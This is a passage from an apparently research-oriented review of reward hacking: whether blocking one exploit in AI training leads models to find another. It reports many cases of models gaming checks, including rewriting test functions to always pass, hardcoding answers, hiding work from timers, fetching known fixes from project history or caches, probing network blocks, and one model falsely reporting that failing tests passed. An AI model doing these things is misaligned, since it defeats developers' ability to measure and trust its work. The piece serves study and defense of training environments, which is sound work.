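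Blocking an exploit changes the proxy, and the theorem applies to the patched version too. Unless the patched proxy agrees with the true reward about every pair of policies, it still ranks some pair wrongly. The result covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it may not carry over directly to a neural network, which can represent only some of the possible policies. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. For infinite sets that contain no open neighbourhood of policies, a safe simplification exists only in some cases.

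*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from that last proof and extends the main theorem from faulty rewards to faulty models of the environment. A world model predicts what will happen after each action, so an agent can train inside it as in a simulator. Some policy will look better than another in the simulator but be worse in reality, unless the ranking of all policies is the same in both or every policy is equally good in one of them. Unlike with rewards, restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a useful safe model exists.

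Small errors can still be tolerable over short periods. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's next-step probabilities are off by at most δ. If the agent looks ahead fewer than √(ε/δ) steps, the simulator and reality never rank two policies in opposite orders by more than ε each. With an error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent must look ahead fewer than 10 steps. Looking 100 steps ahead would require an error below 0.00001. This implies that a developer who closes one gap between a training sandbox and real use can still leave others open, particularly on long tasks.

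*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below that of the starting policy. In the illustration with two exploits, the starting policy has a true reward of 0.396 if only honest work counts. At β = 0.2, the trained policy has 0.327 before the block and 0.392 after it, so it still narrowly counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its repair method can rule out this kind of hackability. Such a guarantee sets a minimum for the true reward, which a policy could meet while still replacing one exploit with another, if it did enough honest work in its other rollouts.

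None of these results gives the probability that training will reach a policy that the proxy overrates. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest that later work weight each misranking by how likely training is to encounter it. In the illustration, at β = 0.2, the proxy is hackable both before and after the developer closes A, yet hacks fall from 18 percent of rollouts to 2 percent.

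## Whether training finds the next exploit

Because training reinforces only what appears in the rollouts, whether it finds an exploit depends on how often the policy tries it. If the policy uses an exploit with probability $p$ in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The term $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that every rollout misses it. For a run of 100,000 rollouts, the formula gives:

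| Probability per rollout | Expected uses | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 1% |

A run needs about $3/p$ rollouts for a 95 percent chance of sampling the exploit at least once. Only rollouts in which the exploit could work count towards $N$, so an exploit that works on one task in 50 has only 2,000 chances in this run of 100,000 rollouts. One success may not be enough for the policy to learn the exploit, because a single rollout usually changes the policy only slightly and the exploit may not turn up again.

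Exploits that people have already seen are rarely this hard to find. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, rejected 14.5 percent of agents' submissions for hacking. The most common exploit, which used less precise arithmetic than the task required, appeared in 6.4 percent, and the fourth most common in 1.6 percent. An exploit one hundredth as common as the fourth would still appear about 16 times in 100,000 rollouts.

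### What changes the odds

An exploit that dominates training can hide the others. If a policy comes to alter its tests in 95 percent of rollouts, an exploit that used to appear once in 1,000 rollouts would appear about once in 20,000, assuming all other behaviors became rarer in the same proportion.

The rarer exploit may also get no reinforcement when it appears. Many training algorithms compare several rollouts of the same task and reinforce those that earn more than the group's average reward. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts alter the tests, one hardcodes the answers, and all 16 earn a reward of 1. None beats the average, so training reinforces none of them. If the developer then blocks test editing, the 15 rollouts earn 0 and the hardcoded one still earns 1. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation, which gives the one successful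 rollout a score of about 3.9, compared with 1 if half the rollouts had succeeded.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in a model they trained to write code for graphics processors. When the model could not write correct code, its hacked answers were probably the only ones that earned any reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately.

More capable models can find more complicated exploits. If an exploit takes four steps and a policy gets each one right with probability 0.1, it completes the exploit once in 10,000 attempts. Raising that probability to 0.3 makes success 81 times as common. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company's coding model found increasingly sophisticated workarounds as it improved. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file.

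*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes similarly inventive exploits by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. One user found that it had redefined the length of a list. Before each experiment, a second model checked the set-up for known loopholes. This worked against common hacks, but others still often emerged.

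Whether training finds the next exploit depends on more than the model's capability. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get reinforcement learning to produce hacking on these problems. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily in their fine-tuning experiments, and in another group's run a GPT-OSS model found a way around tests it could not overwrite.

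Partial reward can lead training to an exploit that it would otherwise almost never sample. Suppose an exploit needs two steps, each with a probability of 0.001, so both occur together once in a million rollouts. If the first step earns some reward by itself and training raises its probability to 0.5, the whole exploit will appear once in 2,000 rollouts.

Dharna and colleagues recount a similar case, in which two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic oscillator. To give the search a starting point, the researchers rewarded any output signal, even noise. This favoured circuits that amplified noise, and some of them picked up radio waves from nearby computers and scored well because the waves looked steady enough. In a simpler case, Baronio and colleagues rewarded code for compiling, and the model produced code that compiled but did not necessarily work.

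Training on a proxy may also prepare a model to hack before it visibly does so. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, argue that this training teaches the model to predict what the proxy will accept. If so, a model whose exploit has been blocked would not have to find the next one by chance.

### Failed hacking, retreat and return

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that two small language models stopped using one way of cheating and later found a better one. They trained Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion) on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, but were never prompted to.

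In roughly the first 10 training steps, both models often rewrote this function, but it rarely helped because their versions still contained real checks, which their solutions failed. Over the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the function, this time replacing the checks with statements that always passed. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

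By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9 percent of test problems when it could. Without access to the tests, it solved 1.2 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for a copy trained without access. Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9 percent and solved 1.9 percent without access, compared with 6.8 percent for the copy trained without it.

The return to hacking depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 shortened the time both models spent solving problems honestly.

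The honest period was long enough for training to sample even a fairly rare exploit. Each step had 256 rollouts, or about 3,800 over 15 steps, so an exploit with a one in 1,000 chance per rollout would have had a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once.

This experiment has no displacement ratio because nobody blocked the early exploit. It failed on its own, much as an exploit does under hardening. The later exploit was a working version of the earlier one, so a developer who counted all test rewriting together would see it fall and then recover, and would not see that one exploit had replaced another.

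### When a model finds a hidden reward

In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company, which provides tools for training AI, describes planting an exploit and measuring how quickly training found it. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on short writing tasks and, without telling it, rewarded it for using a particular word. With $w$ as the weight on the hidden reward, the total was

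$$(1-w)\times\text{visible reward}+w\times\text{hidden reward}$$

The visible reward measured how well the text met the stated requirements, such as having exactly five sentences. In an experiment without such requirements, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the researchers rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
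|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when its run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks are slow to emerge but not impossible, and that no level of rarity is safe. The runs support this only for words about as common as "Tuesday". Each run had 12,800 rollouts (100 steps with batches of 128), so "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times even without reinforcement. A one-in-a-million word would have had about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all. The lowest starting rates are also imprecise. All six starting rates are consistent with counts out of 640 stories, in which case 0.16 percent would be a single story.

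Rewarding one word also changed how often the model used others. In the "Tuesday" run, use of "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, apparently because the model was writing a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, caused almost no such change. Training on one exploit could similarly make another easier or harder to find after the first is blocked.

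In another set of runs, the researchers kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same but changed how they scored the visible task.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward | Steps until half the texts used the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
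| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model found the hidden reward fastest when it could not improve its visible score, because the task was too hard or the score was already perfect. The result for hard tasks agrees with Wu and Tang's. The result for easy tasks may not apply to most exploits, because the model in this experiment could complete the task and also collect the hidden reward. A coding agent that has fixed a bug gains nothing by altering the tests.

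Prime Intellect also tried a rule banning the letter "v", which conflicted with the exploit because the hidden word was "silver". Hacking became easier, because the rule also excluded many ordinary words. Once the visible score stopped improving, only the hidden reward was left to gain. Developers could have the same problem if they block an exploit in a way that makes honest work harder.

Instructions had mixed effects. When the model was told not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it took off at step 53 with this instruction and step 66 without it. Permission to optimise for any scoring pattern also led to an earlier takeoff in the smaller model, at step 51, but in the larger one "silver" did not take off within 100 steps. Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each condition, so some of these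 differences may be due to chance.

### Fixes followed by another exploit

Researchers have described many cases of fixing one exploit and then finding another. Some of the oldest come from digital evolution, which copies the highest-scoring programs or designs with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects these cases from the people who ran the experiments.

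Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jumped. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures became long poles with a heavy top, which fell over and swung their lower end into the air. The new measure stopped rewarding towers for standing still. Krcah's account does not give the share of creatures that cheated before or after the change.

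Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating there. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms could still pass by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up replication. One that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. The patch helped, though the account gives no figure for how much. A later method that compared organisms with their ancestors solved the problem.

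In another case, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon placed every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the search found a different way to violate physical law. They then ended the collaboration, so nobody learned whether another correction would have been enough.

Dharna and colleagues describe two later cases from reinforcement learning. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders ran away across an endless plain, so the researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for going too far. The agents then developed some legitimate strategies, but the seekers also learned to ride on boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls. The ramp exploit apparently relied on the boundary the fix had added. Dharna and colleagues do not report total exploitation before and after the fix.

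In the other case, agents in the game StarCraft II earned points for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields recover and attacked again. Dharna and colleagues report that after a patch, agents left the area under their control, which handed their units to the game's competent AI. But one of the researchers recalls agents leaving the area in the first experiments without the detailed damage rewards. The two exploits arose under different rewards, and the account has no counts to show whether one replaced the other.

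Commercial training has produced similar cases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses to it, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor then began counting these invalid requests as failures.

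The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it did not write. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Both exploits avoided a penalty on difficult tasks, so one could plausibly substitute for the other. But Jackson and colleagues do not report that the first fix caused the second exploit, and they give no combined total for the two exploits.

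Code for graphics processors provides several more examples. The usual task gives a model working reference code and rewards it for writing a kernel, a small program for the processor, that produces the same results faster. Baronio and colleagues found that a small model often copied the reference code. They switched to a stronger model, which wrote kernels for simple operations and left the slow, important ones to the standard library. They then stopped rewarding answers that used the library's operations. They do not report how often either exploit occurred, and replacing the model changed much more than the opportunity to copy.

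*AutoTriton* (2025) describes a model trained with several reward rules, one of which withheld the reward from any code without the marker that identifies a kernel. The model got round the rules by writing a kernel and never using it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the released model in *Dr. Kernel* and found hacking in about 10 percent of cases on one set of tasks. There is no figure for the same model trained without the marker rule, so nobody can tell how much hacking the rule prevented.

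Liu and colleagues used a stricter check, which rejected any program that did not run a kernel. During training with this check, the hacking rate of their larger model fell from about 20 percent to 3 percent. They also trained a smaller model without the check, and its progress stalled after about 50 steps. These results suggest that the check helped, but the hacking rate may not include exploits that the check could not detect.

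With the hacking check in place, the model often wrote a correct kernel for only a trivial part of the program, in one case a part that took 0.014 percent of the running time. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and treat it separately from hacking. It became less common when they also rewarded kernels for covering more of the running time. They don't report how common it was without the check, so the check may have pushed the model from hacking into lazy optimization, or it may only have made existing lazy optimization easier to notice.

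People can also discover an exploit that is not new to the model. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 generated programs, or 32.8 percent, hid work from the timer and so appeared faster than they were. Outside users found another exploit, in which a program delayed the calculation until after the timing had finished. The paper does not establish whether the second exploit became more common after the developers dealt with the first.

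### Why uneventful fixes go unreported

None of these accounts compares total hacking with and without the fix. They are also a poor guide to how often displacement happens, because a researcher who fixes an exploit and sees nothing unusual afterwards has little to write about. Lehman and colleagues asked specifically for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They note that researchers usually treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bugs and move on.

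Selective reporting can make displacement look much more common than it is. Suppose another exploit follows 100 of every 1,000 fixes, and researchers write up 20 percent of those cases but only 1 percent of the other 900. They would publish 20 cases with a second exploit and 9 without one, so displacement would appear in 69 percent of published cases even though it followed only 10 percent of fixes.

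Even these collections include fixes that seem to have worked. In one experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, so the animals evolved to follow the pattern. Randomising the order solved the problem. Robots in a video game stopped walking up walls after the developers fixed a bug in the game engine. An agent playing Pokémon earned rewards for unfamiliar images and stood watching animated flowers and water. After its developer raised the threshold for novelty, it explored the rest of the map.

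The record can also understate displacement, because developers can't report a substitute exploit they didn't notice. Deliberate searches reduce this problem. *MiMo-V2.6* describes searches in which an agent kept finding further weaknesses after each clean-up until it could find no more. To estimate how often one exploit replaces another, developers would need to record every fix in a training run, including those followed by no new exploit, and search equally hard for new exploits after each one.

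## Why suppressing one exploit can suppress others

In the KL calculation, blocking one exploit could never make another rarer, because nothing connected the two. In a real model, the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) determine how likely every response is, so an update that makes test editing rarer can also change how often the model hardcodes answers.

### How one update affects two exploits

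Let $g_A$ be the gradient of $\log\pi(A)$, meaning the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of exploit A fastest, and let $g_B$ be the same for exploit B. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ against A, the probability of B changes by roughly

$$\Delta\log\pi(B)\approx-\eta\;g_A\cdot g_B$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product $g_A\cdot g_B$ is positive, and suppressing A also makes B rarer. When the dot product is negative, suppressing A makes B more common.

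Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy's preference for an exploit over honest work is the sum of two scores, one for hacking in general and one for that exploit. Training against exploit A cuts its weight relative to honest work to a hundredth of what it was, which lowers the sum of its two scores by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). The gradient steps lower both scores equally, by 2.3 each. The general score also counts towards exploit B, so B's weight relative to honest work falls to a tenth of what it was.

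| | Honest | A | B | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| After, with no general score | 87.3% | 0.2% | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| After, with a general score | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | −0.44 |

In this example, a little sharing is enough to cancel displacement. If only about 5 percent of the reduction came from the general score, B would stay at 10 percent.

The last row describes the policy just after training has suppressed A. B still earns reward and appears in about 14 of every 1,000 rollouts. If honest work earns less than B, further training will reinforce B and raise the general score again. For the reduction to last, honest work has to earn about as much as B, or B has to become so rare that training no longer samples it.

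Training may also suppress A while barely changing the general score. A model can learn a narrow exception, such as leaving the test file alone, and if the run rewards other exploits, it loses less reward this way than by giving up cheating altogether.

### Learning one exploit can teach others

In many experiments, learning some exploits made a model more likely to use others. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in less than 5 percent.

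The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, so the difference between them came from how readily they used them. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. If a habit of hacking hardly spreads from one exploit to another in Qwen, blocking one exploit should do little to suppress the others.

An earlier experiment, *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on several datasets with faulty rewards using expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-scoring answers. The model then hacked 2.6 times as often on datasets it had not trained on. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and co-authors fine-tuned models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks, and the models went on to cheat at new and more realistic ones. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward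 hacking generalises* reports that cheating also spread from tasks where it did little harm to tasks where it did more, even though every prompt said the hack was forbidden.

Reward hacking can spread between quite different kinds of task. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained models to exploit a reward model. Training on cheating at code raised the rate of sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user who is wrong) from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating at code from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. These models also earned reward for evading a detector, so ordinary training might produce less spread.

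In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, a team at IBM Research and the University of Notre Dame built four training games with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model marked its own answers and could claim to be right when audits were rare. In another, it could change a score field instead of solving the task. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that skill at one exploit generally carried over to others and helped models discover them faster. Fine-tuning a second model on a cheating model's output also made the second model cheat more. The article gives no rates. Faster discovery matters for displacement because a model that has practised one exploit may need fewer rollouts to find a substitute.

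Models can even pick up a tendency to reward hack without practising any exploit. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on two sets of invented documents that discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. One set described Claude as hacking often, and the other described it as never hacking. Training on such documents could raise or lower the rate of hacking, which suggests that models have some general representation of reward hacking that links its different forms.

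### A set of tricks or a general tendency

The strongest evidence against a single tendency comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on a varied collection of hackable coding tasks. One started from GPT-OSS-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5. Both learned to hack, and they also hacked more often in unfamiliar environments, but the increase was very uneven. In a new environment, they often tried the first exploit that came up and stopped if it failed. The researchers inferred that the models had mostly learned particular tricks and a slight drive to use them, not a general disposition to seek reward. They acknowledged that longer or more varied training might have produced such a disposition.

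In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models in another way. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents about the preferences of its grader, the program that scores its answers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far a model follows its beliefs about the grader.

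Training GPT-OSS to hack raised this difference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The difference rose far less for Kimi. GPT-OSS therefore seems to have learned something broader than a list of tricks, though the test measured only its choice of coding style. The difference also tended to grow during reinforcement learning in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

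Whether blocking one exploit suppresses others depends on what the model has learned. If it has learned separate exploits, blocking test editing leaves the others unchanged. If it has learned a general habit of cheating, blocking one exploit may weaken the rest. A model may instead have learned to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. This tendency is also general, but blocking test editing may teach the model only that test editing no longer earns reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change such a model's beliefs about the reward without changing its preferences. Such a model could show more displacement than one that has learned separate exploits, because it would look for a replacement.

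### A common trigger

Exploits can also be linked because a model turns to them in similar circumstances. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal state that builds up when a task is going badly. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no hacking in any of them. They then took the average difference between the models' internal activations for the two kinds of story, which gave a direction they call "task badness".

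In Qwen3.6-27B, this measure rose over the ten turns before the model edited a test on an impossible coding task, then fell back. It barely rose in runs where the model did not cheat. When the researchers subtracted some of the state while the model worked, its cheating rate on one task fell from 97 to 39 percent. Adding the state on another task raised the rate from 41 to 87 percent.

The model still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass. In the runs where it did not edit them, it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts, so it does not appear to have switched to another exploit. A larger subtraction brought cheating down to zero, but this was because the model repeatedly reported, in 13 of 20 runs, that failing tests had passed.

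Task badness was also higher before Qwen used a quite different exploit, a planted function that returned the answers, though only five runs included that exploit. In GPT-OSS-20B, on the same problems, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Different exploits may therefore share a trigger in some models but not in others.

Where the trigger exists, the effect on other exploits could depend heavily on how a developer blocks the first one. Blocking test editing on an impossible task leaves the agent failing for longer, which might push it towards other exploits. Replacing the task with one the agent can solve would remove the pressure towards all of them.

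### Permitting a hack so that it spreads less

If learning an exploit changes a model's general tendency, a developer who cannot block the exploit might still try to limit what the model learns from it. Inoculation prompting does this by requesting or permitting the hack during training, then removing that instruction afterward.

Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic (2025) tested whether learning to hack rewards leads to other bad behaviour, using reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. They gave a model knowledge of some exploits. Once the model had learned to use them, it also became more likely to sabotage code, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to agree with its training goals. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model hacked in more than 99 percent of cases, but this wider misbehaviour fell by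 75 to 90 percent. Attempts to repeat the experiment on openly available models produced hacking fairly reliably, but produced the wider misbehaviour only sometimes. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether learning one exploit leads to others, because it measured the spread from hacking to other kinds of misbehaviour.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. In one experiment, every example was a program that hardcoded a test's result. A small Qwen model trained on these examples with an ordinary prompt learned to hardcode. When the training prompt asked for code that worked only on the given test, the model hardcoded less after the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions tested, it also gave more correct answers than before training. Instructions unrelated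 to hacking worked much worse.

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles gave a similar result. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100 percent of the time when the prompt included a sentence hinting at it, and almost stopped when the sentence was removed. The models had learned to associate the exploit with the prompt rather than using it regardless of the prompt.

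A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and co-authors, offers an explanation. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, an example of it is less surprising, so training on it puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in other contexts. The method is selective. When every training answer was in Spanish and all capitals, a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish led it to learn the capitals but keep answering in English.

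This selectivity limits what a developer can expect from suppressing one behaviour. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on answers that praised users and told them they were right. Most instructions to give praise reduced the model's later praise, but they did not reduce its agreement with wrong answers, and some increased it. Wording also mattered, as an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than an instruction to "respond" as if it was correct.

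### What happens when a model unlearns one

Evidence that learning one exploit leads a model to others does not show that suppressing one will suppress the others. Learning to edit tests, for example, might teach a model to look for weaknesses in any grader. Punishing test editing later could teach it to avoid that one exploit without removing the broader skill.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested the reverse direction in their 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. Early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with users' political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, and it rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14 percent). A model without this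 training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

When the researchers retrained the model not to cheat on the early tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop. This is a diffusion of benefits, because the retraining did not cover reward tampering. It is weak evidence about current systems, because the tampering was already rare before the retraining and the model dates from 2024. The retraining also rewarded good behaviour on tasks where the model had cheated, whereas some blocks only stop an exploit from working.

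Support is mixed from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area begins to behave badly in many others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on good answers could reverse this, even when the answers came from a different subject or kind of task. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. A developer who measures a drop in untargeted exploits should check whether the model has just begun to write shorter answers that the detector flags less often.

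A defence against one exploit can suppress others because its detector generalises, even if the model has unlearned nothing. Beigi and colleagues trained a detector on one kind of exploit, then used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training models on other tasks. In a setting where models had learned to earn reward by writing at length, a detector trained on sycophancy cut the average response from 347 to 178 tokens. It also reduced cheating at code from 61.3 to 48.2 percent. A detector trained on cheating at code reduced sycophancy from 72.4 to 54.8 percent. In each case the detector acted directly on the second exploit, so this is closer to blocking two exploits with one tool than to a change in the model that carries over from one exploit to another.

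### Deleting the part that learned to hack

The most direct evidence that exploits share parameters comes from an experiment that trained hacking into a removable part of a model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to a language model. When a monitor flagged a rollout as a hack, training updated only the second adapter. All other rollouts updated both. After training, the researchers deleted the second adapter.

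The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code puzzles, in which a model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or changing the puzzle. The monitor recognised only replaced tests. When the researchers used it to penalise rollouts, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26 percent of rollouts, up from 1.6 percent before this training. With the adapters, the model replaced tests in up to 38 percent of rollouts during training. Deleting the second adapter then reduced the total hacking rate to 1.6 percent, below the starting rate of 4.7 percent.

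The model learned only one of the three exploits, replacing the test, probably because that already earned full reward. The result therefore does not show that deletion erased three learned exploits.

A test on a second set of programming problems is more informative. These problems allowed hardcoding, which the arithmetic puzzles did not.

| Qwen3-8B on the programming problems | Hardcoding | All hacks |
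|---|---|---|
| Before training on the puzzles | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| After training, with both adapters | 30.8% | 39.6% |
| After deleting the second adapter | 7.6% | 9.9% |

Training on the puzzles made the model hardcode answers. Removing the parameters that had learned mainly to replace tests also removed this new hardcoding, so the two exploits must have relied on some of the same parameters. Penalizing test replacement, by contrast, left hardcoding on these problems almost as common as in models trained with no intervention.

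However, the link was fragile. The programming problems used nearly the same prompt layout as the puzzles. When Ward and colleagues tried five layouts that differed more, the model hacked about as often in four of them as it had before training, even with both adapters in place, so there was no spread to reverse.

They found a clearer case of joint suppression in six simple environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered questions such as the colour of a banana and earned extra reward for adding one of four words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected all of them except "indeed". When detected words were penalised, the model used "indeed" consistently. When trained with the adapters instead, it learned both the detectable words and "indeed", and deleting the second adapter suppressed both. This may be partly because unflagged rollouts also updated the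 second adapter, so it could learn "indeed" directly. The researchers say their evidence about the mechanism is limited, and that the method will fail if what the adapter learns from detected hacks does not extend to undetected ones.

Deleting parameters is also a much stronger intervention than closing a loophole. Ordinary training has no separate adapter to delete, and it can reduce one exploit through whatever change to the model earns reward most easily. A closer test would start with a model that already uses several exploits, remove the reward for one, and measure how often it uses the others. EleutherAI plans a similar test with its coding problems, in which it would remove the easy opportunities to hack, leave the difficult ones, and measure how far this keeps hacking from emerging.

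## Closing loopholes in the environment

When a developer closes an exploit in the environment, nobody has to judge each rollout, because an agent that tries the exploit gains nothing. Other exploits may still work, and how much the agent shifts to them depends partly on whether the developer has closed one route to a reward or all of them.

### What hardening changes

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer system that contains the program, its tests and ordinary programming tools. Some exploits rely on files that the task's builders left within reach, such as an answer key. The developer can delete these files or store them where the agent cannot read them. Other exploits rely on the tests, which the developer can hide, lock or restore before scoring.

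An agent that can access the scoring code may change how its work is scored, so developers often move scoring out of the sandbox. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes taking only the agent's finished patch and testing it in a separate environment. Nothing else the agent changed can then directly affect the result.

Past fixes are harder to remove because many training tasks are real bugs that programmers repaired long ago, so the answer exists in later versions of the project, in newer releases and in online discussions. The models that Gui tested looked for the answer in leftover branches of the project's history, in the raw storage where discarded versions can survive, and on the project's website. Some also probed the block on network access. *MiMo-V2.6* lists further routes, including installing a newer release and reading the repaired code.

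Deleting the leftover branches closes only one of these routes. The others are close substitutes because they lead to the same repair, earn the same reward and need similar skills. Older cars were similar substitutes for thieves in Britain when only new cars were fitted with steering locks.

Suppose an agent copies the published repair from the project's history in 50 percent of rollouts, gets it by other routes in 20 percent, and works honestly in 30 percent. The developer closes only the history. If the remaining behaviours keep their proportions, as in the simple KL model, copying by other routes rises to 40 percent and the displacement ratio is 0.4. If the developer closes every route, the agent must work honestly in every rollout, assuming it has no other kind of exploit.

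*CodeLift* (2026), which describes a training method for coding agents, comes closer to closing the loopholes completely. It replaces each project's history with a single starting version, removes the link to the online original, and disables the network. The agent then cannot find the fix in the history or online, whatever command it uses.

Even this fix leaves any copies stored elsewhere in the sandbox. In the training described in *Maco-RL*, agents recovered code from build leftovers, duplicate source folders, package archives and software caches. To close every loophole of this kind, a developer has to know every place where the answer might be.

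Closing loopholes broadly can also remove things that honest work needs. Programmers often read a project's history to understand a bug, and the program may not run without outside packages. MiMo-V2.6's developers therefore kept the history up to the start of the task, along with the packages needed to rebuild the program.

### How existing models respond

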